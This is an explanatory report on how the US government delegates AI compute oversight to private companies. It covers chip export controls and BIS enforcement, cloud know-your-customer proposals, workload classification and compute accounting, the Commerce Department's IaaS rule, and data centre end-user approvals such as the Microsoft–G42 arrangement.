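# Who enforces AI compute governance when states delegate oversight to private companies

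## How governments oversee computing power, and where companies come in

AI compute governance is the effort by governments to influence who develops and uses artificial intelligence by controlling or monitoring the computing power, or "compute", behind it. People measure compute either in arithmetic operations or in chips and how long they run. Governments have two main aims. The United States wants to keep the best AI chips away from certain countries, above all China, and several governments want to know who is training the most powerful models.

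Governments do only part of the work of overseeing computing power themselves. Companies that design, manufacture or rent out chips usually know far more than any ministry about where the chips are and who uses them. Governments have therefore come to rely on delegated oversight, in which companies carry out checks, keep records or refuse business because a government requires, authorises or expects them to. This practice is most developed in US export control.

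### Why chips are a practical point of control

An AI developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and chips. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and people can change employers. Chips are physical objects, and very few companies can make good ones. The Californian company Nvidia designs most of the chips used for advanced AI, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) adds that outsiders can detect large installations of chips, sellers can withhold chips from a buyer, and inspectors can count them.

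A training run large enough to require reporting under President Biden's 2023 executive order would use so much electricity that its data center would be hard to hide. The order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, told developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, performs at most about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If a developer got 40% of that speed in practice, 30,000 H100s would need a little over three months to reach the threshold. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw 21 megawatts. A developer would need fewer of the newer chips, but the largest training runs have also grown.

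Export rules need a measure of a single chip, and the American one is total processing performance (TPP): the operations that a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, meaning the number of binary digits in each number that it handles. For one H100 the sum is

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

The H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, and 1,979 × 8 also gives about 15,800. Multiplying by the bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher merely because it works with shorter, less precise numbers. Nvidia's brochures also list speeds twice as high, which assume that the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zero, but the rule does not count that shortcut. One of the thresholds that US rules set in October 2023 was a TPP of 4,800, and the H100's score is more than three times that.

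TPP describes what a chip could do, but not where it is or who is using it. The argument that chips are easy to track because they are physical is weaker here, since a crate of servers is much easier to hide than a data centre. Erich Grunewald, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, describes shell companies in Malaysia or another third country that import chips legally, relabel them, ship them to China and then disappear. Consignments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. This is called diversion, the movement of controlled chips to a user or country not authorised to have them. A customer can also use chips without possessing them. Remote access, the use of chips over a network, lets a company in one country train a model in another, and a count of chips at the border will miss it.

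Governments therefore need different information for each of their two aims. To stop diversion, officials have to trace hardware through a chain of buyers, but to know who trains powerful models, they have to know what happens inside a data centre after the hardware arrives. Companies hold most of both kinds of information.

### How US export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. It writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS restricts AI chip exports for military reasons. The restrictions cover advanced semiconductors that could help China develop AI-powered military systems, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a report by GAO, the auditor that works for Congress.

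An exporter decides for itself whether the regulations require a licence, based on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. If the exporter concludes that it needs a licence, it applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues licences for exports, re-exports and other regulated activities. Otherwise, the exporter ships the goods, and no official approves the sale beforehand. Exporters were assessing their own sales this way long before the AI chip rules existed, so in that sense the state had already delegated the first check to them.

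BIS keeps an Entity List of organisations that cannot receive controlled technology without a licence. For years a listed company could get around the restrictions by trading through a subsidiary with a different name, since, as National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* explains, they did not pass from a parent to a legally distinct subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS adopted an Affiliates Rule to close the gap. It would extend the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties together own 50% or more, such as one where two of them hold 30% and 20%. BIS then suspended the rule, and in November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, the date given in Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). If the rule takes effect, exporters will have to research who owns their customers, because no government list will name every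 company it covers.

Often the outcome depends on what the exporter knew. "Knowledge" in the EAR is broader than in ordinary speech, covering both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will occur. BIS may infer that awareness from conscious disregard of known facts or from wilful avoidance of them. A seller that deliberately avoids asking where its chips are going is therefore not protected by its ignorance, and is in a much worse position than one that asks and is told a plausible lie.

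Much of the delegation happens through this definition, because BIS can influence what counts as a high probability. In May 2025 it published three documents for the chip industry, which a legal commentary on Mondaq (2025) summarises. One listed 11 red flags, including a customer that will not disclose where it or its ultimate parent is headquartered; a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power and cooling for the chips it has ordered; and a cloud company that cannot affirm that its users are not headquartered in China. BIS is looking for companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under US arms embargo, including China (called restricted-country companies here). The same guidance set out seven steps of due diligence and singled out data centres able to run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips.

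None of this guidance created a new duty to investigate, but a company that ignores a published red flag will struggle to argue later that it was unaware of a high probability of a violation. BIS went further in another of the May documents. It announced a high probability that the design and production of certain Chinese AI chips had required a US licence, and warned that anyone who used such chips without authorisation risked punishment. After that announcement, data centre operators anywhere in the world would find it hard to claim they didn't know about the risk.

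The law allows heavy penalties. Under the U.S. Code, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Only a court can impose those penalties, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose civil ones itself, and the statute does not require wilfulness for them. BIS's *Penalties* gives the civil maximum as $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. (The dollar figure dates from January 2025. OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* explains that a government shutdown left the White House budget office without the price data for an update.) The second limit usually applies to AI hardware, because it is the higher of the two for any sale above about $187,000. An unlawful sale worth $50 million exposes the seller to a fine of up to $100 million. BIS can also deny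 a company its export privileges, which might be worse than any fine for a business that sells most of its product abroad. The regulations also forbid causing, aiding or abetting a violation, so a company can break them without exporting anything.

### A small agency with a large remit

Imposing these penalties takes staff. In the most recent official figures, from July 2026, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the enforcement unit had 299 positions and 25 enforcement officials stationed overseas (Kessler, *FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). These staff cover everything BIS controls, in every country, and AI chips are one item among many. Thirteen months earlier, Kessler had put the number of overseas export control officers at 12 and hoped for 30 (Axios, *BIS head defends budget hike request*, 2025). The two categories may not match exactly, but the number has clearly grown.

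Kessler told the committee that his officials had more cases and leads than they could handle and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". He was defending a budget with a smaller increase, from $122 million to $301 million, which provided for 669 positions and 65 officials overseas.

He also described tougher enforcement. Monetary penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and the three recent settlements he listed were $252 million from Applied Materials over chipmaking equipment, $95 million from Cadence Design Systems over chip design software, and $36 million from Bosch over microelectronics and automotive software. None of the three, as he described them, concerned AI chips, and all three companies paid for their own exports or for the diversion of their own products. The one AI hardware case on his list was an indictment of three individuals accused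 of diverting servers through Southeast Asia. His testimony is good evidence that BIS will fine a large company, but it contains much less about what happens to a company that was supposed to monitor others and did it badly.

More staff would help, but governments would still rely on companies. An American official in Kuala Lumpur has no general right to enter a Malaysian data centre, and one who got inside would see racks of machines but not whose programs were running on them. The operator has the customer contracts and usage records. Governments may have no other practical source for this information, particularly when pursuing the second of their two aims.

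### Regulators, intermediaries and targets

*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) offers a political science model of this kind of arrangement. In the conventional model of regulation, a regulator makes rules for a target (R → T). The paper adds an intermediary between them (R → I → T). The intermediary has something the regulator lacks, such as expertise or access to the target, and the regulator uses it to affect the target's behaviour. If a government wants to control which developers rent large amounts of compute, for example, the government is R, the cloud provider is I and the developer is T.

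The intermediary need not care about the regulator's goal. It may act for payment, to avoid a penalty, or to try to shape the rules. This allows forms of capture, the domination of one party by another, that a model with only a regulator and a target leaves out. A target that pays the intermediary may get lenient treatment. An intermediary that understands the industry better than the regulator does may end up steering the regulator.

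Compute fits the model imperfectly. Under the EAR, a chip designer is a target because it needs licences for its own exports, and an intermediary because its choice of customers decides who gets the chips next. The chips may then pass through a server maker, a distributor and a cloud company, each of which knows its own customers well but knows little about its customers' customers. The largest cloud companies also have ties to AI developers. Microsoft has a partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have ties to Anthropic, so a provider asked to supervise a developer may be its business partner. Some developers run their own data centres and have no outside provider. Heim and colleagues recognise this difficulty and want the same rules to apply to a company's internal use of its own chips. This would close a gap in coverage, but the company would still have no independent supervisor.

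Their paper is also the source of a useful list of what compute providers could do for a government. It names four functions:

- Securing: the provider protects models and data from theft and its data centres from attack.
- Keeping records: it retains selected information about who used how much compute, which investigators can consult after an incident.
- Verifying: it checks who a customer is and whether the customer's activity complies with the rules.
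- Enforcing: it limits or refuses service to a customer that breaks them.

Reporting to the government is separate from keeping records. A provider can keep records for years and hand them over only when the law requires it, or a rule can require the provider to report certain large training runs without being asked.

Some of these functions burden providers much more than others. Customers already pay for security, and usage records are largely a by-product of billing. Verification is harder because customers regard their work as confidential, and how much a provider can learn about a workload without reading the customer's code and data is partly a technical question. Enforcement means turning away revenue, perhaps to a competitor with looser checks. Companies are therefore likely to volunteer for security and record keeping but resist verification and enforcement. Heim and colleagues present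 these functions as a conceptual model, not a blueprint ready for use. When they wrote in 2024, the US had taken steps towards record keeping, but verification and enforcement were still proposals.

### Duty, authorisation and company policy

"Delegation" covers at least three legal situations, and public debate often runs them together.

A government can legally require companies to check their customers. Airlines must verify who their passengers are and refuse boarding in specified cases. Banks must carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product. The government can punish a company for failing to make a required check, even if the customer turns out to be harmless.

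A government can instead authorise a company to make formal statements that have legal effect. In January 2025, BIS let approved chip packaging firms attest that a chip fell below a controlled size, and that attestation allows a sale to go ahead without the licence it would otherwise need. Approved firms gain a privilege that their unapproved competitors lack, and the natural sanction is to take it away.

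A company can also adopt its own policy under political pressure. For example, it might send inspectors to a customer's data centre, though no rule requires it to, because legislators have been asking questions and a stricter law may be coming. The company decides how thoroughly to inspect, whether to publish what it finds, and whether to continue.

The boundaries between these situations are not firm. The red flags of May 2025 were only guidance, but a company that ignores them takes a legal risk because they bear on whether it had "knowledge". An exporter's voluntary questionnaire can become normal industry practice and later a licence condition. Even so, which situation a company is in largely determines what a government can do when the checking fails.

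### Five questions

Five questions make it possible to compare arrangements as different as a cloud company's identity checks and a laboratory's test report.

**Authority** concerns what the government has required or permitted the company to do, and in what legal form. *Enriching the RIT framework*, a later article by Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, stresses how an intermediary gets its position and who selects it. An auditor that the government appoints may behave quite differently from one that the target hires, even if both have the same powers on paper.

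A chip designer knows its direct buyers and a data centre operator knows its tenants, but either may be unable to identify the final user.

Whether a company enforces a rule depends partly on what it gains or loses by doing so. A cloud provider that rejects a suspicious customer loses a sale at once, while the penalty for accepting the customer is uncertain and may be years away.

Accountability depends on who finds out when the company fails and who can punish it. BIS has only 299 enforcement positions for all US export controls, so it will often learn of a failure from a journalist, a competitor or the company itself.

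A company's role in oversight may grow over time and become hard for the government to take back. Black, in *The Role of Third Parties in Regulatory Systems*, draws on financial regulation to warn that third parties extend a regulator's capacity but also make it dependent on them. Kruck (2017), in *Asymmetry in Empowering and Disempowering Private Intermediaries*, traced how this happened with credit rating agencies, the private firms that grade the risk of loans and bonds. For decades, regulators wrote the agencies' grades into their rules. After the 2008 financial crisis they tried to reverse course and largely failed, because they had few substitutes and investors kept using the grades. Kruck expects an intermediary to be harder to dislodge the more power it already had, the more authority it received and the longer the regulator relied on it. The first of these conditions applies to Nvidia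 and the largest cloud companies, which were already powerful before any government asked them to check a customer.

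## Cloud providers asked to identify their customers

In 2023, a Chinese company that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent them from an American cloud company. No US law required the cloud company to identify the customer. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed closing this gap by requiring cloud companies to check their largest customers, much as banks check theirs. Three months later, the Commerce Department proposed a much broader rule with some of the same features. The next president then removed the legal basis for the part about AI.

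Egan and Heim opposed banning Chinese customers from American clouds, as a bill before Congress would have done. The US cannot recall an exported chip or control how it is used, and the owner can combine it with others. A cloud company, by contrast, can cut off a customer at any time and knows how much compute each customer is using. They thought a ban would give up this advantage, lose American companies business, and encourage China to rely on its own chips or rent elsewhere.

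### A threshold, records and reports

Their scheme would apply only to customers whose total computing use, measured in operations, passed a threshold. They suggested starting at about the amount used to train models such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which would have covered only a handful of models in 2023. The government would review the threshold regularly with industry, and might lower it as better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute, or raise it if society got better at coping with powerful models.

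A provider cannot know in advance how much a customer will eventually use. Egan and Heim therefore propose that it keep a running total, send warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off any customer that reaches the threshold without completing the checks. They expect few customers to reach it unexpectedly, because anyone who wants thousands of chips usually has to reserve them and negotiate with a sales team, and most developers use either far less than the threshold or far more.

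Under these checks, a customer would supply proof of incorporation, a list of directors, and the names, nationalities and home addresses of its beneficial owners, meaning the people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it. The provider would compare these details with government registries, ask what the compute was for, and watch for use that did not match the stated purpose. It would also keep records of the customers it accepted and rejected.

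Providers would have to report some customers to the government. A company on the Entity List is an easy case, but other possible warning signs listed by Egan and Heim require judgement: unclear funding, a director affiliated with a research institution in a country of concern, large flows of data to such a country, or a request for much more compute than the most advanced models normally need. Reporting every doubtful case would annoy legitimate customers, and a provider that reported very few might never be caught.

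Egan and Heim recognize that a regulator might not notice when a cloud provider does its checks badly, because cloud companies understand their own systems far better than officials do. They propose a new unit in the Commerce Department to run the scheme, with spot checks, rewards for whistleblowers, and the power to order a provider to stop serving a customer. They also want substantial fines for deliberate violations, because American banks largely ignored their reporting duties until regulators began to punish them.

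### What a provider can learn without reading customer data

All of this depends on providers being able to learn something useful without reading their customers' code. Heim and colleagues looked at privacy policies and spoke to large and small providers to find out what providers already record. The table lists the main kinds of record.

| Record | Examples | What it helps establish | Can a customer falsify it? |
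|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, card data, IP address | Identity | Yes, much of it |
| Billing data | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Type of workload, amount of compute | Very difficult or impossible |
| Measurements across the cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Type of workload, amount of compute | Yes, probably with a loss of performance |
| Measurements inside each machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Type of workload, amount of compute | Yes, probably with a loss of performance |
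| Contents | Code, training data, model settings | Almost anything about the workload | Providers normally cannot inspect it |

A provider's most reliable records are the ones it needs for billing, which show how much hardware a customer used but not who the customer was. Identity matters most for export control, but providers have to establish it from the details that are easiest to fake, and AI tools can now produce convincing pictures of identity documents. Heim and colleagues think identification is still feasible for the very largest customers because there are so few of them. A provider could afford to commission an intelligence report on the owners of a customer that large, as banks sometimes do for risky clients, but not for everyone who rents a server.

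A provider might next want to determine what kind of work the customer is doing, which Heim and colleagues call workload classification. In 2024, they expected a very large training run to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with heavy traffic between the machines in characteristic patterns and little traffic to the outside world. A model answering questions from the public should look different because it has to exchange data with its users. Six commercial providers told them in interviews that companies often collect this kind of data already to run their services more efficiently.

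There is some experimental evidence that classification works. Researchers trained software on measurements from more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips, and it could tell ten kinds of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. But the test was much easier than the real task would be. Researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware, and nobody was trying to fool them.

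Even 95% accuracy might not be enough. Suppose ten of a provider's 1,000 large workloads are training runs that it should report. If the software misclassifies 5% of the rest, the provider will have about 50 false alarms alongside the ten real cases. Heim and colleagues would therefore ask customers to declare what they are doing, use the software to check the declarations, and have staff follow up on any mismatches. A customer could disguise a training run by using the chips inefficiently, but this would be expensive on a run costing tens of millions of dollars.

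### Counting operations

Compute accounting, the estimation of how many operations a customer has used, is simpler. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If the customer gets 40% of that speed, the total is

10,000 × 7.8 million × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.40 ≈ 3 × 10^25 operations.

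The provider knows the number of chips and the rental period from its billing system, and the peak speed from Nvidia's specifications. It has to estimate the utilisation, assumed here to be 40%, unless it measures activity on the machines. At 30% the total would be 2.3 × 10^25 operations, and at 50% it would be 3.8 × 10^25.

The provider does not always need the estimate. Even if these chips ran at full speed for all 90 days, they would perform only 7.7 × 10^25 operations on 16-bit numbers, which is below the 10^26 at which Biden's order required reports. But the chips run twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the maximum would then be about 1.5 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. The provider cannot tell from the chip-hours it bills which kind of number the customer used, so it would need more information to rule out a reportable run.

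The total also includes all the customer's other work on the chips, such as experiments and failed attempts. Egan and Heim suggest that a developer's total use might be two to four times the amount used in the final training run. On that basis, a customer that used 3 × 10^25 operations may have trained a model with roughly 10^25. The provider's figure is best treated as an upper limit on the size of any one model.

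A bigger problem is that each provider sees only its own machines. If the customer rented 10,000 chips from each of four providers for the same period, it would have about 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total, above the 10^26 threshold. Each provider would see about 3 × 10^25 and have no reason to report the customer. Bank customers do something similar, known as structuring, when they split a large cash deposit into small ones to avoid a report.

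Heim and colleagues doubt that many developers could avoid the threshold by splitting a training run among providers. Each new generation of models tends to need about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold were set just above today's models, the developer of a next-generation model would need more than ten providers to stay below it at each one, and few companies can supply compute on that scale. The argument is convincing for a model far above the threshold but not for one just over it, because a developer could hide that run by splitting it between two providers.

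Splitting a run between providers in stages is also easier than spreading it over several companies' data centres at the same time, because chips working on the same model have to exchange data constantly. A developer could train for three months with one provider, then copy the unfinished model to another and continue there.

To catch runs done in stages, Heim and colleagues want providers to look at how fast a customer can compute, as well as the total computing done. Biden's order required owners of computing clusters to report any capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s, so a customer with 10,000 would be well below it. A regulator would need a much lower threshold to catch such runs, and would then have to look into more innocent customers.

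Providers could also share information about their customers, though Egan and Heim point out that US competition law may restrict such sharing between rivals, and they want the government to issue guidance. They mention a cryptographic technique, private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names that appear on both their customer lists without revealing the others. This would not help much if a developer used a different shell company for each contract.

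### The rule that the Commerce Department proposed

The government's own plan was first aimed at hackers, who could rent American servers, use them for an attack and move to other servers before investigators caught up. In January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose customer checks for companies that sell infrastructure as a service (IaaS), or rent out servers on which customers can run their own software. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 added reports on the training of AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published that January, combined the two in a single proposed rule.

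Under the rule, each US provider would have needed a customer identification programme to verify its foreign customers and keep records about them. According to the legal summary *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024), the programme would have had to be written and risk-based, and US resellers would have needed one too. Providers would also have had to certify their programmes to the Department.

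This part of the rule had no compute threshold, so it applied to a foreign customer renting one ordinary server as well as to one renting 10,000 H100s. Egan and Heim had suggested a compromise, with light checks for all customers and thorough ones above a threshold. Providers would also have had to find out which customers were foreign, which they could hardly do without asking American customers for some information too.

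A provider often sells through a foreign reseller and may never deal with the final customer. The rule would have required providers to make their foreign resellers verify their own customers, and to stop supplying any reseller that did not report large training runs. The provider would then have passed those reports on to the US government. In effect, the government was asking American companies to regulate foreign ones on its behalf by threatening to cut off their service.

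A provider would have had to file a training report when it had "knowledge" of a transaction that could allow a foreign person to train a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. According to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), the report would have included the customer's name and address, means of payment, email and IP addresses, and the existence of the training run.

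The rule left the Secretary of Commerce to set the technical conditions that determined which models counted. These conditions would be binding, and the Secretary would update them as the technology changed. The law firm Morrison Foerster warned in its summary, *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, that the definition could cover every sufficiently large model. Providers therefore had to comment on a reporting duty without knowing how many customers it would affect.

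A company could have applied for an exemption from the identification requirements by describing its programme for preventing abuse of its services. The Secretary would then have decided whether the programme followed the best security practices. The exemption could have covered a whole company, one type of account or a foreign reseller. A good argument for it is that a provider that spots attacks quickly may do more for security than one that keeps a thorough file on every customer. But such a provider would not necessarily know who was training a model, so the exemption suited the rule's original purpose better than the purpose added in 2023.

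After an investigation, the Secretary could also have ordered providers to refuse or restrict accounts. An order could have applied to a particular foreign person with a pattern of malicious cyber activity, or to customers from a whole country where such activity was common. Heim and colleagues note that the government would have had no explicit power to make a provider stop a training run merely because somebody might misuse the finished model.

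The reporting scheme did not cover American customers. Biden's order required US developers to report their own large training runs, but nobody was assigned to check those reports against cloud providers' records. Heim and colleagues wanted to add that check but expected it would probably need new legislation. The emergency powers behind the proposed rule apply to dealings with foreigners.

### Objections, support and what became of the rule

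The Department had asked for early views in September 2021 and received 21 comments, which it summarised in the 2024 proposal without naming the commenters. The comments came two years before anyone proposed reports on AI training, so they concern only customer checks and the powers to restrict accounts.

Commenters generally favoured verifying the identity of all prospective customers, and many supported record keeping across a wide range of services. They also reported that providers had no standard for what information to collect from new customers, though most asked for an email address and a means of payment. An email address is weak evidence of identity, so even modest checks would have been a real change for many companies.

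Most commenters thought the requirements would be a burden, and some doubted that they would achieve anything, since a competent attacker can get around an identity check. Lu, drawing partly on October 2021 letters from two technology policy groups, lists some of the ways: stolen identity documents, shell companies, and purchased accounts that somebody else has already verified. This objection is strong against checks on millions of small accounts but weaker for a customer that wants 10,000 chips for three months, because the seller then has time to investigate and a large contract at stake.

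Other commenters worried about European and Californian privacy law, or wanted providers to decide for themselves which customers needed closer checks. Many hoped that companies following good security practices could avoid the cost of the new rules, while some thought that any exemption would defeat the purpose of the executive order. Several warned that foreign customers would move to foreign providers if the US government could order their accounts closed. A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications made similar criticisms in 2023. According to Heim and colleagues, the committee said that identifying every foreign customer would do little against cyber threats, raise privacy problems, and make American providers less competitive.

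Microsoft had publicly called for customer checks on advanced AI computing. Egan and Heim treat this as a sign of goodwill, and it may be, but Microsoft could also afford a compliance department more easily than a small competitor. Heim and colleagues warn that such rules may strengthen the largest cloud companies.

The Department took comments until 29 April 2024. On 20 January 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14148 revoked Biden's AI order, including its instruction to collect reports on foreign training runs (Federal Register, 2025). The instruction to identify foreign customers remained in force because it came from Trump's own 2021 order. A March 2026 notice extending the national emergency over cyber attacks still lists that order among the measures taken (Federal Register, 2026). The Department could therefore return to the customer identification half of the rule without a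 new presidential order, but Lu still called it a draft in autumn 2025, more than four years after Trump first asked for it.

### Encrypted data and the Constitution

In a student Note in a Harvard law journal, Lu asks whether a government could lawfully make cloud companies look at what their customers are doing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers encrypt their data and, in many cases, keep the keys. They also sell "confidential computing", which uses special hardware to prevent the cloud company from reading data even while a chip is processing it. Lu is concerned that the proposed rule covered models based on what they might be able to do, which a provider may not be able to judge without seeing the data.

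She begins with the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. A private company can search files on its own servers without violating it, unless it is acting as the government's agent. Courts have dealt with this question mainly in cases about images of child sexual abuse. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court ruled that Google was not a government agent, because the law made Google report any images it found but did not make it look for them.

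Lu thinks the proposed rule would have passed the same test. It would have required a provider to report the training runs it knew about, but not to look for them. This helps the provider's legal position but weakens the rule, because a company that must report only what it knows has a reason to know as little as possible. A customer who wanted to avoid a report could help keep the provider uninformed by choosing confidential computing.

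A law that forced providers to search would be much easier to challenge. A customer would still have to show a reasonable expectation of privacy, and Lu argues that encryption provides one, as a lock on a briefcase does. The legal scholar Orin Kerr disagrees, comparing encryption to writing in code or a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment has not traditionally protected. Lu replies that an outsider can translate a language but cannot guess a modern key, and that the Supreme Court has become more protective of digital records since Kerr wrote in 2001. Her reply seems persuasive, but the courts have not yet decided the question for data in the cloud.

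The proposed rule was about foreign customers, and foreigners outside the United States have a much weaker claim to Fourth Amendment protection than Americans do. She does not discuss this difficulty. Her argument would matter more for a scheme that covered American developers, such as the one Heim and colleagues would like.

Lu's other argument concerns the cloud companies' rights under the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to silence it. Courts usually allow the government to require plain facts from a business if the demand is not too burdensome. Lu accepts that chip-hours and payment details would qualify, though an opinion about whether a model could help hackers might not. She also argues that forcing a provider to write software to break its own encryption would be compelled speech, because it would contradict the company's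 public promises about privacy.

This part is less certain. Courts have treated some computer code as speech, but the leading encryption cases involved academics who wanted to publish their code, and many judges distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function. Apple raised the same issue in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI found another way into the phone, and the court never fully resolved the question.

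Heim and colleagues would say most of this is avoidable because ordinary business records are enough. Lu agrees that those records probably have no constitutional protection. Under a doctrine dating to a 1979 case about dialled telephone numbers, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give a company in the normal course of business. On her reading, a rule requiring only names, payments and amounts of compute would probably be lawful.

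Whether the records are enough depends on what the government wants to know. They can show how much compute a customer used, as accurately as the utilisation estimate allows, and can often distinguish training from other work. They can also help identify the customer, though a determined customer can lie. But chip-hours and power readings cannot show whether a model is designed for hacking or for translating novels, and the proposed rule covered that sort of capability.

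Even workload classification could cause legal trouble if the government acted on the results. If a provider's software flags a training run, no employee looks into it, and officials then open the customer's files without a warrant, their search may go further than the provider's did. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether that is allowed. Officials would be safer using the flag as grounds for a warrant, but a warrant is of limited use when only the customer has the encryption key.

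The Secretary of Commerce could have avoided much of the problem by defining the models by compute alone, so that providers could check a number instead of making a judgement. The rule would have been cruder, catching large harmless models and missing small dangerous ones. Egan and Heim accept that drawback, although they acknowledge that some models far below their threshold already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons. Confidential computing might eventually offer something better, by letting a customer prove one fact about a model, such as its result on a safety test, without revealing anything else. When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, nobody had fully tested this in commercial use.

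## Approved data centre operators and the Microsoft–G42 arrangement

A government can choose which cloud companies to trust instead of making every one check its customers. It investigates an operator once, in detail, and then lets that operator receive controlled chips without a new licence for each delivery. The operator then polices its own site, deciding who may enter the building and who may rent the machines.

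This kind of approval became valuable in 2023, when the US began requiring licences to send advanced AI chips to most of the Middle East. Lennart Heim gave the United Arab Emirates (UAE) as an example in *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 ChinaTalk podcast. Microsoft needed a licence to equip a data centre there, and G42, an Emirati AI company, needed another to import chips from the American firm Cerebras. With a single approval, Microsoft could build in many countries.

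### The Data Center Validated End-User programme

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had run a validated end-user (VEU) programme since 2007, at first for civilian factories in China. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened the programme to data centres on 2 October 2024. An operator could apply itself, or a prospective supplier could apply on its behalf, according to BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748*.

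Applicants described their ownership, their sites, and the security of their buildings and networks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could also demand detailed information about their customers and compliance procedures, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* (2024), and the host country had to give the US government assurances about the technology. A committee from the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce decided each case. BIS listed end customers and compliance plans among the factors the committee weighed.

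An approved operator had to keep records, report to BIS twice a year and admit American officials for on-site reviews. During a visit, officials could count chips and check physical security, but they could not easily see who was renting the machines or approve each new tenant in advance. The programme therefore gave the government a fairly good check on hardware diversion, but it relied mostly on the operator's diligence to control remote access.

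The committee could remove an operator from the list. New deliveries would then need a licence, but removal would not recover chips already delivered. A company could also lose its status without doing anything wrong. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw the older kind of VEU approval from Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China because its policy had changed. An operator planning a building to last 20 years would have to allow for that possibility.

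### Universal and national approval

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 rewrote the data centre programme when it was little more than three months old. The rule required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips anywhere in the world, with some exceptions. Companies from the United States and 18 allied countries could receive chips in those countries fairly freely, while China and other arms-embargoed countries remained barred from receiving them. Everyone else needed a licence, an exception or VEU approval. The rule split VEU approval into two versions.

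Universal approval let companies from the United States and certain allied countries build data centres around the world under a single authorisation, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. In exchange, they had to place no more than 25% of their computing power outside the allied group and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An American operator with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have put at most 70,000 in the UAE.

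National approval was for companies from other countries, such as G42, and covered one country at a time. Its limit was an absolute number that rose to the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s by 2027. BIS could check a national operator's limit by adding up deliveries to one country. To check a universal operator's limit, it needed the company's total computing power worldwide, which only the company knew. The most trusted operators were therefore the hardest to check, though they would have risked the usual penalties by reporting a false total.

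Both kinds of operator also faced security standards modelled on those the US government sets for its own cloud suppliers. *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, gives 15 January 2026 as the date for the baseline obligations. Most of the rule's other requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

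The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether Commerce should have sent its announcement to Congress, as agencies must do with new rules. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO found that the promise to rescind the rule was not yet a final decision, but that the instruction not to enforce it was itself a rule. Commerce had not submitted that instruction to Congress. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that in the meantime companies could not be sure which parts of the old text still applied.

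### Microsoft and G42

Microsoft's arrangement with G42 is the best-known case of a large American operator acting as an intermediary between Washington and a foreign customer. It was set up by contract, before the data centre programme existed. G42 is based in Abu Dhabi, and its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser. It had worked with Chinese companies, including Huawei, and American officials and legislators feared that US technology would leak through it. By the end of 2023, G42 was saying it would phase out Chinese hardware.

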